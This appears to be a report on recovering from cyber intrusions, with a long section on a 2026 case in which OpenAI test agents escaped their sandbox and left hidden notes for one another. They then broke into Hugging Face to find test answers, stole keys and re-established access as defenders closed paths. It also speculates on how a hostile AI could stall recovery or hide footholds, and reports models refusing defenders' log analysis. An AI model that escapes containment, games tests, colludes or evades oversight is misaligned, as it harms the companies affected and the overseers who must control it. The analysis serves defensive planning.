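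Longer logs would help, but they wouldn't guarantee that investigators found everything an intruder did. Logs cover only the kinds of event they were set up to record, and an intruder with administrator rights may be able to delete entries or turn logging off. Activity under a stolen password looks like normal work, and a foothold that nobody is using creates no entries. Investigators also search mainly for methods they have seen before. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told Congress in early 2021 that only the attacker knew everything it had done.

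How much a search that finds nothing should reassure responders depends on how good the search was. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they think there is an even chance that a foothold has survived the clean-up. If their search would catch four out of five footholds and finds nothing, the chance that one remains falls to about 17%. If poor logs mean the search would catch only two out of five, the chance falls only to about 38%. Repeating the same search hardly changes this, because it will probably miss the same things again.

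Agencies were slow to improve their logging. The White House budget office ordered them to reach the most advanced level of its logging standard by August 2023. GAO found that only 3 of 23 had done so by then and 17 were still at the lowest level, labeled "not effective".

All this favours a clean rebuild when the intruder is skilled and the records are poor. CISA told agencies to reinstall machines that a known malicious action had altered, but said they might not need to reinstall those where the intruder had read data without leaving signs of a change. That saves a lot of work but depends on agencies recognising the signs. An organisation that wipes every machine doesn't have to rely on those signs, though its backups and firmware may still be compromised. For a company with good logs and a short intrusion, eviction is still the sensible choice.

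### The same group at Microsoft

In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the Russian group behind SolarWinds, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had been reading some of its corporate email since late November. The hackers had tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account that did not require a second login step. They used that account to reach the mailboxes of senior managers and of legal and cybersecurity staff. Microsoft noticed on 12 January, after about seven weeks.

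The hackers had first tried to find out what Microsoft knew about them, which is a good reason to keep eviction plans out of ordinary email.

The attack continued after it was discovered. In March, Microsoft said the group was using passwords and other secrets from the stolen emails to get into more systems, and had reached some of Microsoft's source code and internal systems. The group's password-guessing attempts had risen as much as tenfold between January and February. In April, CISA ordered federal agencies whose correspondence with Microsoft had been stolen to look for exposed passwords and change them.

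Nothing Microsoft published suggests that the group had kept its access since the SolarWinds period. It found a new way in through a forgotten account, even though Microsoft is one of the world's best-equipped technology companies. New hardware would not have prevented the second wave, because the hackers already had the emails. An organisation that replaced its network after an AI had read the contents would have to assume that the AI knew every password, key and network plan stored there. Its customers and suppliers would have to assume the same.

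### Salt Typhoon and the telecom carriers

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to the Chinese government, stayed hidden for much longer. According to Fortune (2025), the FBI says the campaign began in 2019 and investigators discovered it only in 2024. In August 2025 the bureau warned that the campaign had affected organisations in more than 80 countries. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that the group broke into at least nine major US telecom and broadband companies, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The group also reached the systems carriers use for court-ordered wiretaps.

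T-Mobile did better than most because it caught the hackers early. In 2024, after months of searching for suspicious activity, its security chief and three colleagues went to a datacentre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system (SC Media, *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers*, 2026). PhoneArena (2026) reported that the hackers had reached some routing equipment at the edge of the network but not its core or its customers' data. T-Mobile later restarted the router in isolation to study it, but by then it was too late to learn anything about the attackers.

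The larger carriers' position is less clear. In early December 2024, more than six months into the investigation, officials said the hackers still had access and that nobody knew its full extent, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks* (2024). Total Telecom reported that by the end of that month AT&T was reporting no foreign government activity in its networks, while Verizon said it had "contained" the activity. Verizon's wording does not rule out that the hackers were still in its network.

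In May 2025, people close to the US investigations were still not convinced that the Salt Typhoon hackers had been fully removed from telecom firms, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI awaits signal that Salt Typhoon is fully excised from telecom firms* (2025). Later that year the head of the FBI's cyber division, Brett Leatherman, called the hackers "largely contained" and "dormant" in telecom networks, according to a repost of an item from The Verge. Dormant hackers are the hardest to detect from logs. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he believed the hackers were still inside and that different parts of the government had given him conflicting information, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*.

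Outsiders can't check, because the carriers have not released the evidence. Senator Maria Cantwell asked the security firm Mandiant for its assessments of the two networks, but AT&T and Verizon told it not to provide them and it refused, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Senator says AT&T and Verizon blocked release of Salt Typhoon security reports* (2026). The companies may have a fair reason, since such documents could help the next attacker, but they also have lawsuits and regulators to worry about. Cantwell, meanwhile, was campaigning against the FCC's November 2025 decision to withdraw security rules introduced after the hack. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Experts Agree U.S. Communications Networks Remain Vulnerable Following Salt Typhoon Hack* sets out her case, including the FCC's admission that weaknesses "are still being exploited".

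In February 2026, FBI cyber official Michael Machtinger said the threats from Salt Typhoon were "still very much ongoing", CyberScoop (2026) reported. *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026) reported that federal officials were still describing the group as a threat in September. These warnings could just as easily refer to new attacks as to old footholds, so they don't prove that any particular carrier is still compromised. But two years after the discovery, the public has only the carriers' own statements as evidence that their networks are clean.

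A related case suggests that banning companies from a network can also leave their equipment in place. US regulators denied or revoked the licences of three Chinese state-owned carriers between 2019 and 2022 but never made them remove their equipment or leave American datacentres, according to The Next Web's *Chinese carriers were pushed out of US networks*. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) found the companies still "deeply embedded" in the American internet long afterwards. The committee also suggests that this equipment may have helped keep Salt Typhoon's infrastructure running, but that is less certain. Chinese experts reject the suggestion in Chen's *US Congress ‘Salt Typhoon’ report politicizes cybersecurity, lacks technical evidence* (2026), an article in the state-run Global Times.

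The carriers could settle the argument about their suspect routers by replacing them, but the hackers might still come back. An FBI official expects the hackers to keep the stolen data "in perpetuity" for later attempts, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts* (2026). Many of the weaknesses are in how the networks work together. Gallagher found that a June 2022 report, which CISA commissioned and then withheld for four years, warned that attackers anywhere in the world could readily compromise US national networks. The bill that Warner and Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2026 would give a working group 18 months to write better security practices for carriers, but carriers would not have to follow them.

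## Emergency rebuilds after destructive attacks and mass outages

Outsiders still can't tell whether the carriers that Salt Typhoon entered are clean. A destructive attack is easier to detect because the damaged machines stop working. Its victims have to rebuild immediately and will pay a great deal to do it quickly, so their experience is good evidence of how fast a clean rebuild can go.

Recovery times vary widely. The shipping company Maersk reopened its key applications in six days, while the British Library was still restoring services after two and a half years. The table also includes the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which was caused by an error rather than an attack.

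| Case | Machines affected | First important service | Full or nearly full service | Cost | What made recovery possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, 2012 | 30,000 to 35,000 | 12 days (main internal network) | About 5 months | Unknown | New disks, and oil production on separate networks |
| Maersk, 2017 | About 49,000 reinstalled | 6 days (key applications) | 10 days to 5 weeks | $250m to $300m | One surviving copy of its login directory |
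| Ireland's health service, 2021 | At least 6,300 encrypted, over 70,000 shut down | Days (main login system) | 130 days | €51m in the first year | A key released by the attackers |
| British Library, 2023 | Much of its server estate | 79 days (catalogue search) | Unfinished after 2.5 years | Estimates from £1.6m to £7m | Safe copies of its collections |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | Unknown | 25 days (payments and parts), 38 days (production) | About 11 weeks | £196m in one quarter | A staged restart and help for suppliers |
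| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | 8.5 million | Hours for some users | About 10 days | $5.4bn for large US companies | A known fault with a simple repair |

The costs are not comparable. Some cover only the repairs and others include lost business, and the CrowdStrike figure is an insurance analyst's estimate.

### Aramco's disks and Maersk's directory

On 15 August 2012 a program called Shamoon began erasing office computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company. Aramco said the attack damaged about 30,000 computers, according to Al Defaiya's *Cyber Attack Damaged 30,000 Saudi Aramco Computers* (2012). Chris Kubecka, a security consultant the company hired afterwards, puts the number above 35,000. Kubecka recounts in *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown* (2015) that Aramco disconnected itself from the outside world the same day. The company kept producing oil because its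 wells and plants ran on isolated networks.

Aramco then sent staff to factories in Southeast Asia to buy 50,000 hard disks, paying extra to jump the queue, according to CNN's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015). Technicians can usually reuse a wiped disk, but replacing the ones Shamoon had wiped was presumably quicker. The swap left the rest of each computer in place, including the firmware on its main circuit board, so Aramco's response fell between a clean rebuild and replacement.

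Kubecka told CNN that the purchase briefly halted supplies to everyone else and raised disk prices worldwide for months. This is hard to believe, because manufacturers shipped more than 500 million disks in 2012, and Aramco bought roughly an hour's output. Floods in Thailand had already made disks scarce, which is a more likely reason for the high prices. One rich company can re-equip itself without straining the world market, as long as few others are trying to do the same.

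Accounts of how long the recovery took also differ. Aramco announced on 27 August, 12 days after the attack, that it had restored its main internal network. CNN reports that the company took five months to bring its system back online, with a newly secured network. Both may be right, since a company can reconnect its main offices long before it has rebuilt every branch.

Maersk's recovery is the most famous of these cases, but its figures also need some care. On 27 June 2017 the destructive program NotPetya spread through the company, which handled about one in seven of the world's shipping containers. The following January its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that Maersk had installed 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days (IT Pro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*), an average of 4,900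 machines a day. According to Supply Chain Dive, he said such a job would normally take six months.

The word "new" is misleading. SecurityWeek took Snabe to mean that staff had reinstalled the software on existing machines, which fits his remark that Maersk had to "reinstall" its entire infrastructure. The full rebuild may also have taken longer than ten days. Deloitte, a consultancy that sent more than 130 people to help, puts it at five weeks in *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk’s global cyber attack*. Snabe was probably counting the days until most staff could work again. Customers noticed an improvement sooner, because Maersk reopened its key applications on 3 July, according to Smith (2017) in *World’s Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack*.

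Reinstalled PCs are of little use if nobody can log in. Maersk kept about 150 synchronised copies of its Active Directory login system, and NotPetya wiped every copy it could reach. Andy Greenberg's *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (2018), an investigation for Wired, reports that staff found one intact copy in Ghana, where a power cut had taken the machine offline before the attack. The connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data to the recovery centre in England, and none of the local staff had a British visa, so one of them flew to Nigeria and handed the disk to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London.

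Maersk was lucky that the power failed in Ghana, and also that NotPetya did its damage within hours, so the copy of the directory there dated from before the attack. An intruder that had been in the network for months could have added its own accounts to the directory, and all 150 copies would have included them.

According to Snabe, Maersk lost only 20% of its volume during the rebuild because employees booked and tracked cargo by hand. They could do this because ports, customers and phone companies were mostly still working.

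### Why Ireland needed four months

Criminals attacked Ireland's public health service on 14 May 2021 with ransomware, software that encrypts files so that the owner has to pay for a key. The service had more than 70,000 devices and 4,500 servers at about 4,000 sites. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), a review commissioned by the service's board, found evidence of encryption on more than 2,800 servers and 3,500 workstations. PwC treats these figures as minimums because staff had rebuilt some machines before investigators could examine them.

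The health service shut down all its systems to stop the ransomware spreading, so it had to restore many machines that the criminals had never encrypted. PwC counts more than 87,000 systems eventually recovered. On the first morning, 31 of the country's 54 acute hospitals cancelled some services. Five radiotherapy centres stopped treatment, and some cancer patients could not safely continue without new scans because the hospitals had lost access to their treatment plans.

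Six days after the attack, the criminals released a decryption key for free. Mandiant, the health service's security contractor, confirmed that the criminals' decryption program worked, reverse-engineered it, and wrote its own version to avoid running theirs on hospital computers. Even with the key, staff had decrypted only 47% of the servers after one month and 94% after two. They had recovered all the servers and 99% of the applications by 21 September, 130 days after the attack.

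Without the key, the health service would have needed far longer to recover. Staff had started restoring from backups, but the ransomware had encrypted some of these, and the service copied data to offline tape only periodically. *Financial impact of cyber security attack* (2022), a report by Ireland's Comptroller and Auditor General, adds that many systems would have had to be restored from disks or tapes, which is slow. PwC thinks some data would have been lost permanently. A misaligned AI that wanted to stay in a network would have no obvious reason to hand over a key, and its victims could not safely trust one.

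Much of the delay came from missing information. The health service had no complete list of its devices or applications, no offline copies of its network diagrams and no central list of staff contacts. Nobody had decided in advance which clinical systems to restore first. Staff spent weeks finding out who owned each application and what else it needed to run. A few people knew much of this from memory, so everyone else had to wait for them. Managers became worried enough about burnout to bring in occupational health staff.

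Reconnection was slow for a better reason: Mandiant checked each hospital's systems before letting it back on the network. Hospitals where the attackers had been active first got internal systems only, then limited internet use, then normal service. However, PwC records that at least one potentially compromised system was reconnected before the checks were finished. Parts of the health service that still used paper coped best.

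In 2021, the health service spent €37 million on running costs and €14 million on capital, mostly hardware, because of the attack. The auditor's total excludes extra staff time and the costs of independently run hospitals. The health service estimated that the security improvements PwC recommended would cost another €657 million over seven years, more than ten times the cost of the first year's recovery.

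### The British Library's old software

Unlike Ireland's health service, the British Library had a safe copy of its most important data, but it still took much longer to recover. On 28 October 2023, a ransomware gang encrypted or destroyed many of its servers. The British Library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024) explains that its digital collections survived but that it had no working servers to restore them to. The library had bought new equipment before the attack and began building on it in December.

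Servers were easier to restore than software. The Library could not restore several important programs, including its main library management system, because their makers no longer supported them or they would not run on modern, secure machines. It had to choose new software, adapt its work to it and move the old data across. In *British Library*, a written answer to Parliament in July 2025, the minister Twycross (2025) said the Library had to rebuild its entire technology infrastructure.

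Readers regained services gradually. They could search the main catalogue from 15 January 2024, though staff processed orders by hand. The Library had restored access to all its printed collections by October 2024, according to Fine Books & Collections' *British Library Cyber Attack* (2024). In *Restoring our services* (2025), the Library scheduled a new catalogue with online ordering for 15 December 2025 and said it was still rebuilding its infrastructure "from the bottom up". Electronic books and journals that publishers must deposit by law became available in its reading rooms again in April 2026, according to the British Library's *Electronic legal deposit material available* (2026). A month later the Library was still restoring systems, according to Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026).

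Nobody has a firm total for the cost. Computer Weekly's *British Library ransomware attack could cost up to £7m* put the rebuild at £6 million to £7 million, about ten times the ransom demand, while Civil Society's *British Library to renew entire IT system as it reveals £1.6m cyber attack loss* gives a much lower figure. The British Library's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024/25* puts capital spending on technology at only £2.8 million in the year of the attack and £0.7 million in the next. Staff and cloud subscriptions would be extra, but equipment prices were not the main obstacle. The Library's technology department was overstretched before the attack and then had to replace dozens of systems at once.

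A government could speed up a more urgent rebuild by lending specialists and ordering software companies to help. But a government order could not make a program from the 1990s run on a modern server, and hospitals and utilities also have many such programs. Just over a third of the Irish health service's servers had outdated software when the criminals attacked.

### Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers

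Jaguar Land Rover, Britain's largest carmaker, shut down its systems after discovering an attack on 31 August 2025. Its factories stopped for more than five weeks. By 25 September it had restored some of the systems it used to pay suppliers, distribute spare parts and register cars for sale. Production restarted in stages from 8 October and returned to normal levels by mid-November.

Maersk's employees could take bookings by phone, but a car factory is hard to restart partially because its assembly line needs thousands of parts to arrive in the right order, and computers schedule all of them. Jaguar Land Rover's suppliers had working computers but no orders, so some sent their workers home. The British government guaranteed a loan of up to £1.5 billion to protect the supply chain, and the carmaker paid some suppliers in advance.

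The company recorded £196 million in direct costs for the quarter. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that assesses damage from cyber incidents, estimated the loss to the British economy at £1.9 billion across about 5,000 organisations. After an attack in April 2025, the retailer Marks & Spencer had to stop online orders but kept its shops open. It recorded costs of £131.3 million, according to Maguire (2026), in *BusinessBite live blog*. The cost of a shutdown depends heavily on what the organisation can still do without its computers.

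### Repairing 8.5 million computers by hand

Each of these organisations rebuilt at a time when the rest of the world was available to help. In the CrowdStrike outage, thousands of organisations needed repairs on the same day. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent out a faulty update on 19 July 2024 that made Windows computers crash whenever they started. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to download the correction.

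Somebody had to start each of these computers in safe mode, delete one file and reboot. If the disk was encrypted, they first had to type a 48-digit recovery key. Some companies had stored their keys on servers that had also crashed.

Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike reported that more than 97% of the Windows machines running its software were online by the evening of 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. This implies an average of at most about 1.5 million repairs a day over the first five and a half days. Fewer were done by hand, because CrowdStrike's percentages include computers that never crashed, and some that did crash recovered after repeated restarts.

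Even so, this is very fast. Thousands of IT departments worked in parallel, following the same short instructions, which they could read on phones and unaffected computers. They did not have to wipe anything, restore data or wonder whether a repaired machine was safe. Wiping and reinstalling 8.5 million computers would take much longer, so the CrowdStrike rate is best treated as an upper limit when estimating the speed of large-scale rebuilds.

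Repairing the machines did not immediately restore the services that relied on them. Delta Air Lines had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to its chief executive, and cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, at a cost of around $500 million. Its crew-scheduling program could not keep up with the backlog of changes, so even with working computers, aircraft and pilots, Delta did not know where to send its crews.

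### What the fast recoveries had in common

Every organisation that recovered quickly could get help from others that were still working. Aramco got replacement disks from factories, Maersk got help from Deloitte, and CrowdStrike's customers got a fix from CrowdStrike, whose own systems still worked. Ireland's health service recovered more slowly, and would have taken even longer without Mandiant and the Irish army, which organised much of the early response.

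These organizations also had something sound to restore from. Maersk had one copy of its network directory, in Ghana, and ordinary backups of many servers. CrowdStrike's customers had the computers themselves, since only one file was bad. The British Library had its data but had lost the software needed to use it. A good backup must therefore include working copies of programs as well as data.

Staff could also travel, and they could call each other over networks run by other organisations. The British Library's crisis team met by WhatsApp video call because its email was down. Irish health workers used mobile phones, fax machines and face-to-face meetings, and the response became noticeably better organised once its leaders moved into one building. Two people carried Maersk's directory to England by plane.

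Finally, the attackers had stopped by the time the victims rebuilt, so the victims had to guard against a second attack but not fight off a continuing one. Shamoon and NotPetya did their damage in one burst and had no operator trying to undo the repairs. The Irish health service cut off its attackers by disconnecting from the internet, and the attackers then gave it the decryption key. The gang that attacked the British Library wanted money and published the stolen data when the library didn't pay.

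Obvious damage also helped recovery, because staff could see from an encrypted server or a blank screen which machine needed work. With a hidden AI, responders would have to shut down services that seemed fine. Ireland's decision to switch everything off is the closest precedent, and hospitals accepted it partly because the attack was plain to see.

### If suppliers, backups and communications failed together

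Communications would be the easiest of the three to replace. People can meet in person, send couriers and use radios, and a small country could gather most of its key responders in one building within a day. Meeting in person would work much less well for a company like Maersk, which has offices in more than 120 countries. Responders might hesitate to trust a phone call if an AI could listen in or imitate a colleague's voice.

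Suppliers are a problem mainly at larger scales. Unopened computers that left the factory before the compromise would still be usable, but a whole sector would soon use up the stock.

Backups are the hardest thing to do without in a rebuild. An organisation can buy another laptop or download another operating system, but it can't buy another copy of its patient records. If every backup was made after the intrusion, staff have to choose between restoring data that may be compromised and starting with empty systems. They could limit the risk by restoring only plain records, such as names, dates and test results, and no programs or login accounts. This takes a lot of checking and would not reveal records the AI had quietly changed.

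Losing all three together would be much worse than these separate problems suggest, because each victim used what still worked to replace what it had lost. Maersk lost its directory, so it used phones to find another copy and aircraft to collect it. Aramco lost its disks and flew people to the factories to get replacements. Without reliable phones, Maersk's staff in England might never have learned about the machine in Ghana, and finding it would not have helped if they had no clean computers to restore the directory to.

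None of these victims lost everything. The British Library probably came closest in technical terms, and it kept its data, its suppliers and its cloud-based payroll. Its two and a half years of rebuilding are an imperfect guide to a national emergency, which would attract far more people and money. Maersk's ten days are a worse guide, because they depended on almost every advantage that a wider compromise would remove. Organisations could keep some of those advantages by storing offline backups and spare equipment.

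An attacker that was still active could defeat even a well-supplied rebuild. Maersk could put each PC back to work as soon as it was ready, but staff facing an active AI would have to finish a separate network before anyone could use it. Reconnecting one suspect machine early, as happened in Ireland, could then let the AI into all the new machines.

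## The 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The attackers in those cases were people or simple programs. In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure in response. This is the first well-documented case of a company rebuilding its systems because AI agents had acted against their developer's intentions.

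By 16 July, three days after the last reported activity in its systems, Hugging Face had rebuilt the machines it knew the agents had compromised. OpenAI had more trouble with its own systems. It cleaned up one of them in early July, but agents were misusing it again the day after tests resumed.

### How far the agents got

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Agents got out and searched Hugging Face's systems for answers to the test. They spent about two and a half days of the four-and-a-half-day campaign there, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the whole campaign, most of which failed.

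According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and took full control of at least one machine. They also gained administrator rights or similar control on several clusters, groups of servers that staff manage as one system. They got from the first server to that point in less than 13 hours. They copied passwords and keys for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network, code and staff messaging system. They also altered some private source code, but the change never reached the software that Hugging Face runs.

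The agents worked together, although OpenAI had meant each to work alone. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that investigated the incident, found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with each other and roughly 700 had joined the attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

According to *Every credential was a read*, an analysis by the security company Delinea, Hugging Face's monitoring system correctly pieced the attack together but failed to escalate it. Much of the intrusion took place over a weekend. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agents rebuilt their access whenever defenders closed one path. This makes it very risky to evict intruders by closing paths one at a time. The agents could have done this without noticing the defenders, because hundreds of them were trying thousands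 of routes and some would have found another way in anyway.

### Rebuilding whatever was in doubt

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company had fixed the two flaws that let the agents in, removed their footholds, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the stolen passwords and keys, and tightened the rules on what could run on its clusters. The company was still replacing other keys as a precaution, so the three days are a minimum for the whole clean-up. It gave no cost or completion date.

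The figure of one third comes from a post by Rob T. Lee for SANS, a security training institute. Lee co-wrote *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, published in late July. The figure is credible because the post-mortem draws on a firsthand account from Hugging Face's response team, and Lee writes that the team reviewed it. But Lee does not specify whether the figure refers to machines, clusters or computing capacity. It is also unclear how much of this work Hugging Face had finished by 16 July.

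The team rebuilt so much because it could not tell harmless leftovers from malicious software. The agents had left code from their test across the servers. Because the test was about attacking software, this code looked just like rootkits, the programs intruders use to hide in a machine. The logs were also confusing because they contained long stretches of the agents' own commentary, and Lee warns that an AI attacker leaves behind evidence it has partly invented. Analysts could have spent weeks on these files and still misjudged some. Rebuilding every doubtful machine made most of those judgements unnecessary.

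Rebuilding a server on suspicion alone makes sense if that takes less work than investigating it, which was probably true here. The Cloud Security Alliance lists "immutable infrastructure" among the methods that worked. Companies that use this method delete a running server and start a new one from a stored master copy, called an image, instead of repairing the old one. At least some of Hugging Face's servers were in rented clouds, where this can take minutes. Servers that process other people's datasets probably also hold little data that isn't stored elsewhere. Few of the Irish health service's servers would have been so easy to replace.

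A hostile AI could exploit this approach, because the amount of work depends on how much of the system the defenders distrust, which may be far more than the intruder changed. To slow a recovery, an AI could leave suspicious but harmless files on thousands of machines, and the owners would have to rebuild all of the machines or accept the risk. Hugging Face could manage the extra rebuilding, but a hospital that did the same might have to close wards.

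### Replacing the keys

New machines would not have kept the agents out if the agents still had working keys. Kaspersky's *Lessons from the Hugging Face breach caused by OpenAI agents* reports that one stored file of secrets contained 136 keys. When staff replace a key, they have to update every program that uses it, or the program stops working. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their own access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

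On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face. It had already replaced two of them. This unintended check on Hugging Face's replacement of credentials is reassuring, but it covers very few of the keys the agents could have copied.

Hugging Face's public services seem to have stayed online. The company apologised for "any disruption" but mentioned no shutdown, and it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models and datasets. It also checked the software packages it publishes and found them clean. If the agents had altered those packages, other companies might have needed to rebuild too.

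Early accounts of the damage were incomplete. In late July, Lee wrote that, according to Hugging Face, the agents had taken no user data. But OpenAI reported in August that they had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. The file was test material, so the harm was probably small, but Hugging Face had rebuilt its compromised machines well before anyone published a full list of what the agents had taken.

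### Why the choice of AI model mattered

Hugging Face gave the logs to its own AI agents because nobody could have gone through 17,600 actions by hand in a few days. The agents rebuilt the timeline, listed the keys the intruders had touched and separated real damage from noise. The company estimates that this took hours instead of days.

The team first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. They ran it on Hugging Face's own computers, so they also did not have to send the stolen passwords in the logs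 outside the company.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) now advises companies to choose such a model in advance and test whether it can analyse malicious code. AI developers can also give trusted defenders fewer restrictions. Hugging Face has since joined an OpenAI programme of this kind, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This access helps with refusals, but defenders still need a connection to the developer and confidence in its model.

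That confidence might be misplaced after an attack by a misaligned AI. When Hugging Face published its disclosure, it did not know which model had attacked it. A company in the same position could unknowingly use a copy of the intruder to investigate, and if that model was protecting itself, it could leave its best foothold out of the timeline. A model that the company downloaded before the attack is safer, as long as it isn't misaligned too. Responders could also compare the findings of models from different developers, which would take longer but make one model's omissions easier to spot.

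### OpenAI's clean-up that lasted a day

OpenAI's agents had begun misusing a service that supplied them with software packages two months earlier. On 8 May an agent with an impossible task tried to break into the service to reach the internet. From 12 May agents used it to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had used it to get online. An internal team saw signs of the notes and the internet access around that time, but the leaders who later handled the response did not know how significant the notes were.

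On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to the cybersecurity test and decided they did not need to stop the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents had gained administrator rights over the package service on 26 June, but OpenAI discovered this only on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use crashed the service.

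OpenAI then took the service offline, cancelled the agents' credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on 7 July. The next day agents found a new way to leave notes and were starting to reach the internet again. Three days later they had broken into Hugging Face.

The rebuild removed what the agents had left in the service, but OpenAI kept running the same models, and they still had a reason to break out. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. The agents that found the new way to leave notes had been in training while the first message board was open, and may have learned then to look for such a channel. If so, rebuilding a server could not remove that knowledge, because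 it was in the model weights.

On 19 July, OpenAI agents running on a different model found a signing key and the code to use it, which earlier agents had left in readable storage. They used these to create new administrator credentials for themselves and took over a research cluster, without needing a hidden program or an old account that was still open. To prevent this kind of attack, CISA told agencies to reset their master login key early in the SolarWinds clean-up.

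The second clean-up was much more thorough. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. It wiped the machines it knew were compromised and began fully rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It eventually removed the package service from that research environment. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also paused some of its AI training.

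This time OpenAI dealt with the models as well. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work using the main model's family and secured the weights. On 29 July it shut down another version, which it had missed because hardly anyone was using it. OpenAI owned the computers, knew what it was looking for and had good reason to hurry, yet it still took more than a week to find every version. A government would find it much harder to search for copies on other people's machines.

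### Advantages that Hugging Face had

OpenAI's cooperation gave Hugging Face information from the intruder's side, which the SolarWinds victims never had. OpenAI had the agents' written reasoning, the tools they had built and many of their messages to each other, and it could tell Hugging Face what the agents had copied and where they had stored it. But OpenAI did not notice the activity on its own systems until 19 July, two days after it had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

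The agents were also looking for test answers and did not appear to be trying to survive. Many already had an answer that the test would have accepted. They kept going because they had read a public description of the test and wrongly inferred that OpenAI's version also checked how they had found the answer. Forlini reports that Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's account of the intrusion, noticed that the agents had run every destructive cloud command only as a simulation. An AI that wanted to stay could have damaged backups, altered published software or kept a few stolen keys for later.

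Most of the activity came from an internal prototype that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards and did not intend to release. The case is therefore weak evidence of how often publicly available models would do this, but better evidence of what they will soon be able to do, since OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities. OpenAI could restrict access to its prototype's weights, but nobody can withdraw an open-source model from the thousands of people who have already downloaded it.

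Hugging Face also had clean images to rebuild from, outside forensic specialists to call and a working internet. It did not report replacing any hardware, so any altered firmware would still be in place. The agents had full control of at least one machine but little reason to tamper with its firmware, because doing so would not have helped them pass a test.

A clean rebuild after an AI intrusion is realistic for a single company with good images and a cooperative developer. Hugging Face managed it without a vetted model ready and after its alarm had failed to reach anyone in time, so a better-prepared company could probably do it faster. But if the developer could not shut the model down, new agents could attack the rebuilt machines as soon as they went online, as happened to OpenAI in July.

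## Isolated government networks as a refuge

Hugging Face was able to rebuild because the internet, its cloud suppliers and its outside specialists were still available. If an AI had compromised much of the internet, a government would need somewhere else to work from. The obvious candidates are the separate networks it already keeps for classified work. The best known of these are SIPRNet and JWICS in the United States.

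Isolated government networks could probably keep a government's leaders and armed forces in touch with each other, but could not carry much else. They may not be safe even for that, because the US Department of Defense has spent 2026 installing the latest commercial AI models on its classified networks.

### How the separation works

SIPRNet, the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, carries information classified up to Secret for the US military and some civilian agencies. JWICS, the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System, carries top-secret intelligence. Both resemble a private internet, with their own websites, email, chat and video calls, and most of their computers are ordinary models running ordinary software. The military depends on SIPRNet in combat as well as in offices. The deputy director of the agency that runs it said that "the 'fight' is fought on SIPRNet" (quoted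 in Demarest, 2022, *Pentagon’s secret communications network to get upgrade from Booz Allen*).

Neither network is air-gapped in the strict sense of having no connection to outside networks. Inside a building, classified computers have their own cables and sit in controlled rooms. Between buildings, their traffic often travels over the same long-distance fibre as everyone else's, some of it leased from telecom companies, and encryption keeps it separate. An intruder in a telecom company's routers could not read the messages without breaking the encryption, but it could stop them from arriving. If the telecom networks were compromised, each base might have a clean local network but no reliable link to other bases.

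Data also crosses the boundary every day. Filtering gateways check files of approved types and pass them between networks. Data diodes let data flow in only one direction, so a classified network can receive weather reports, for example, without sending secrets back. Staff carry other files across on discs. Much of what comes in is software, because classified computers need the same security fixes as any others.

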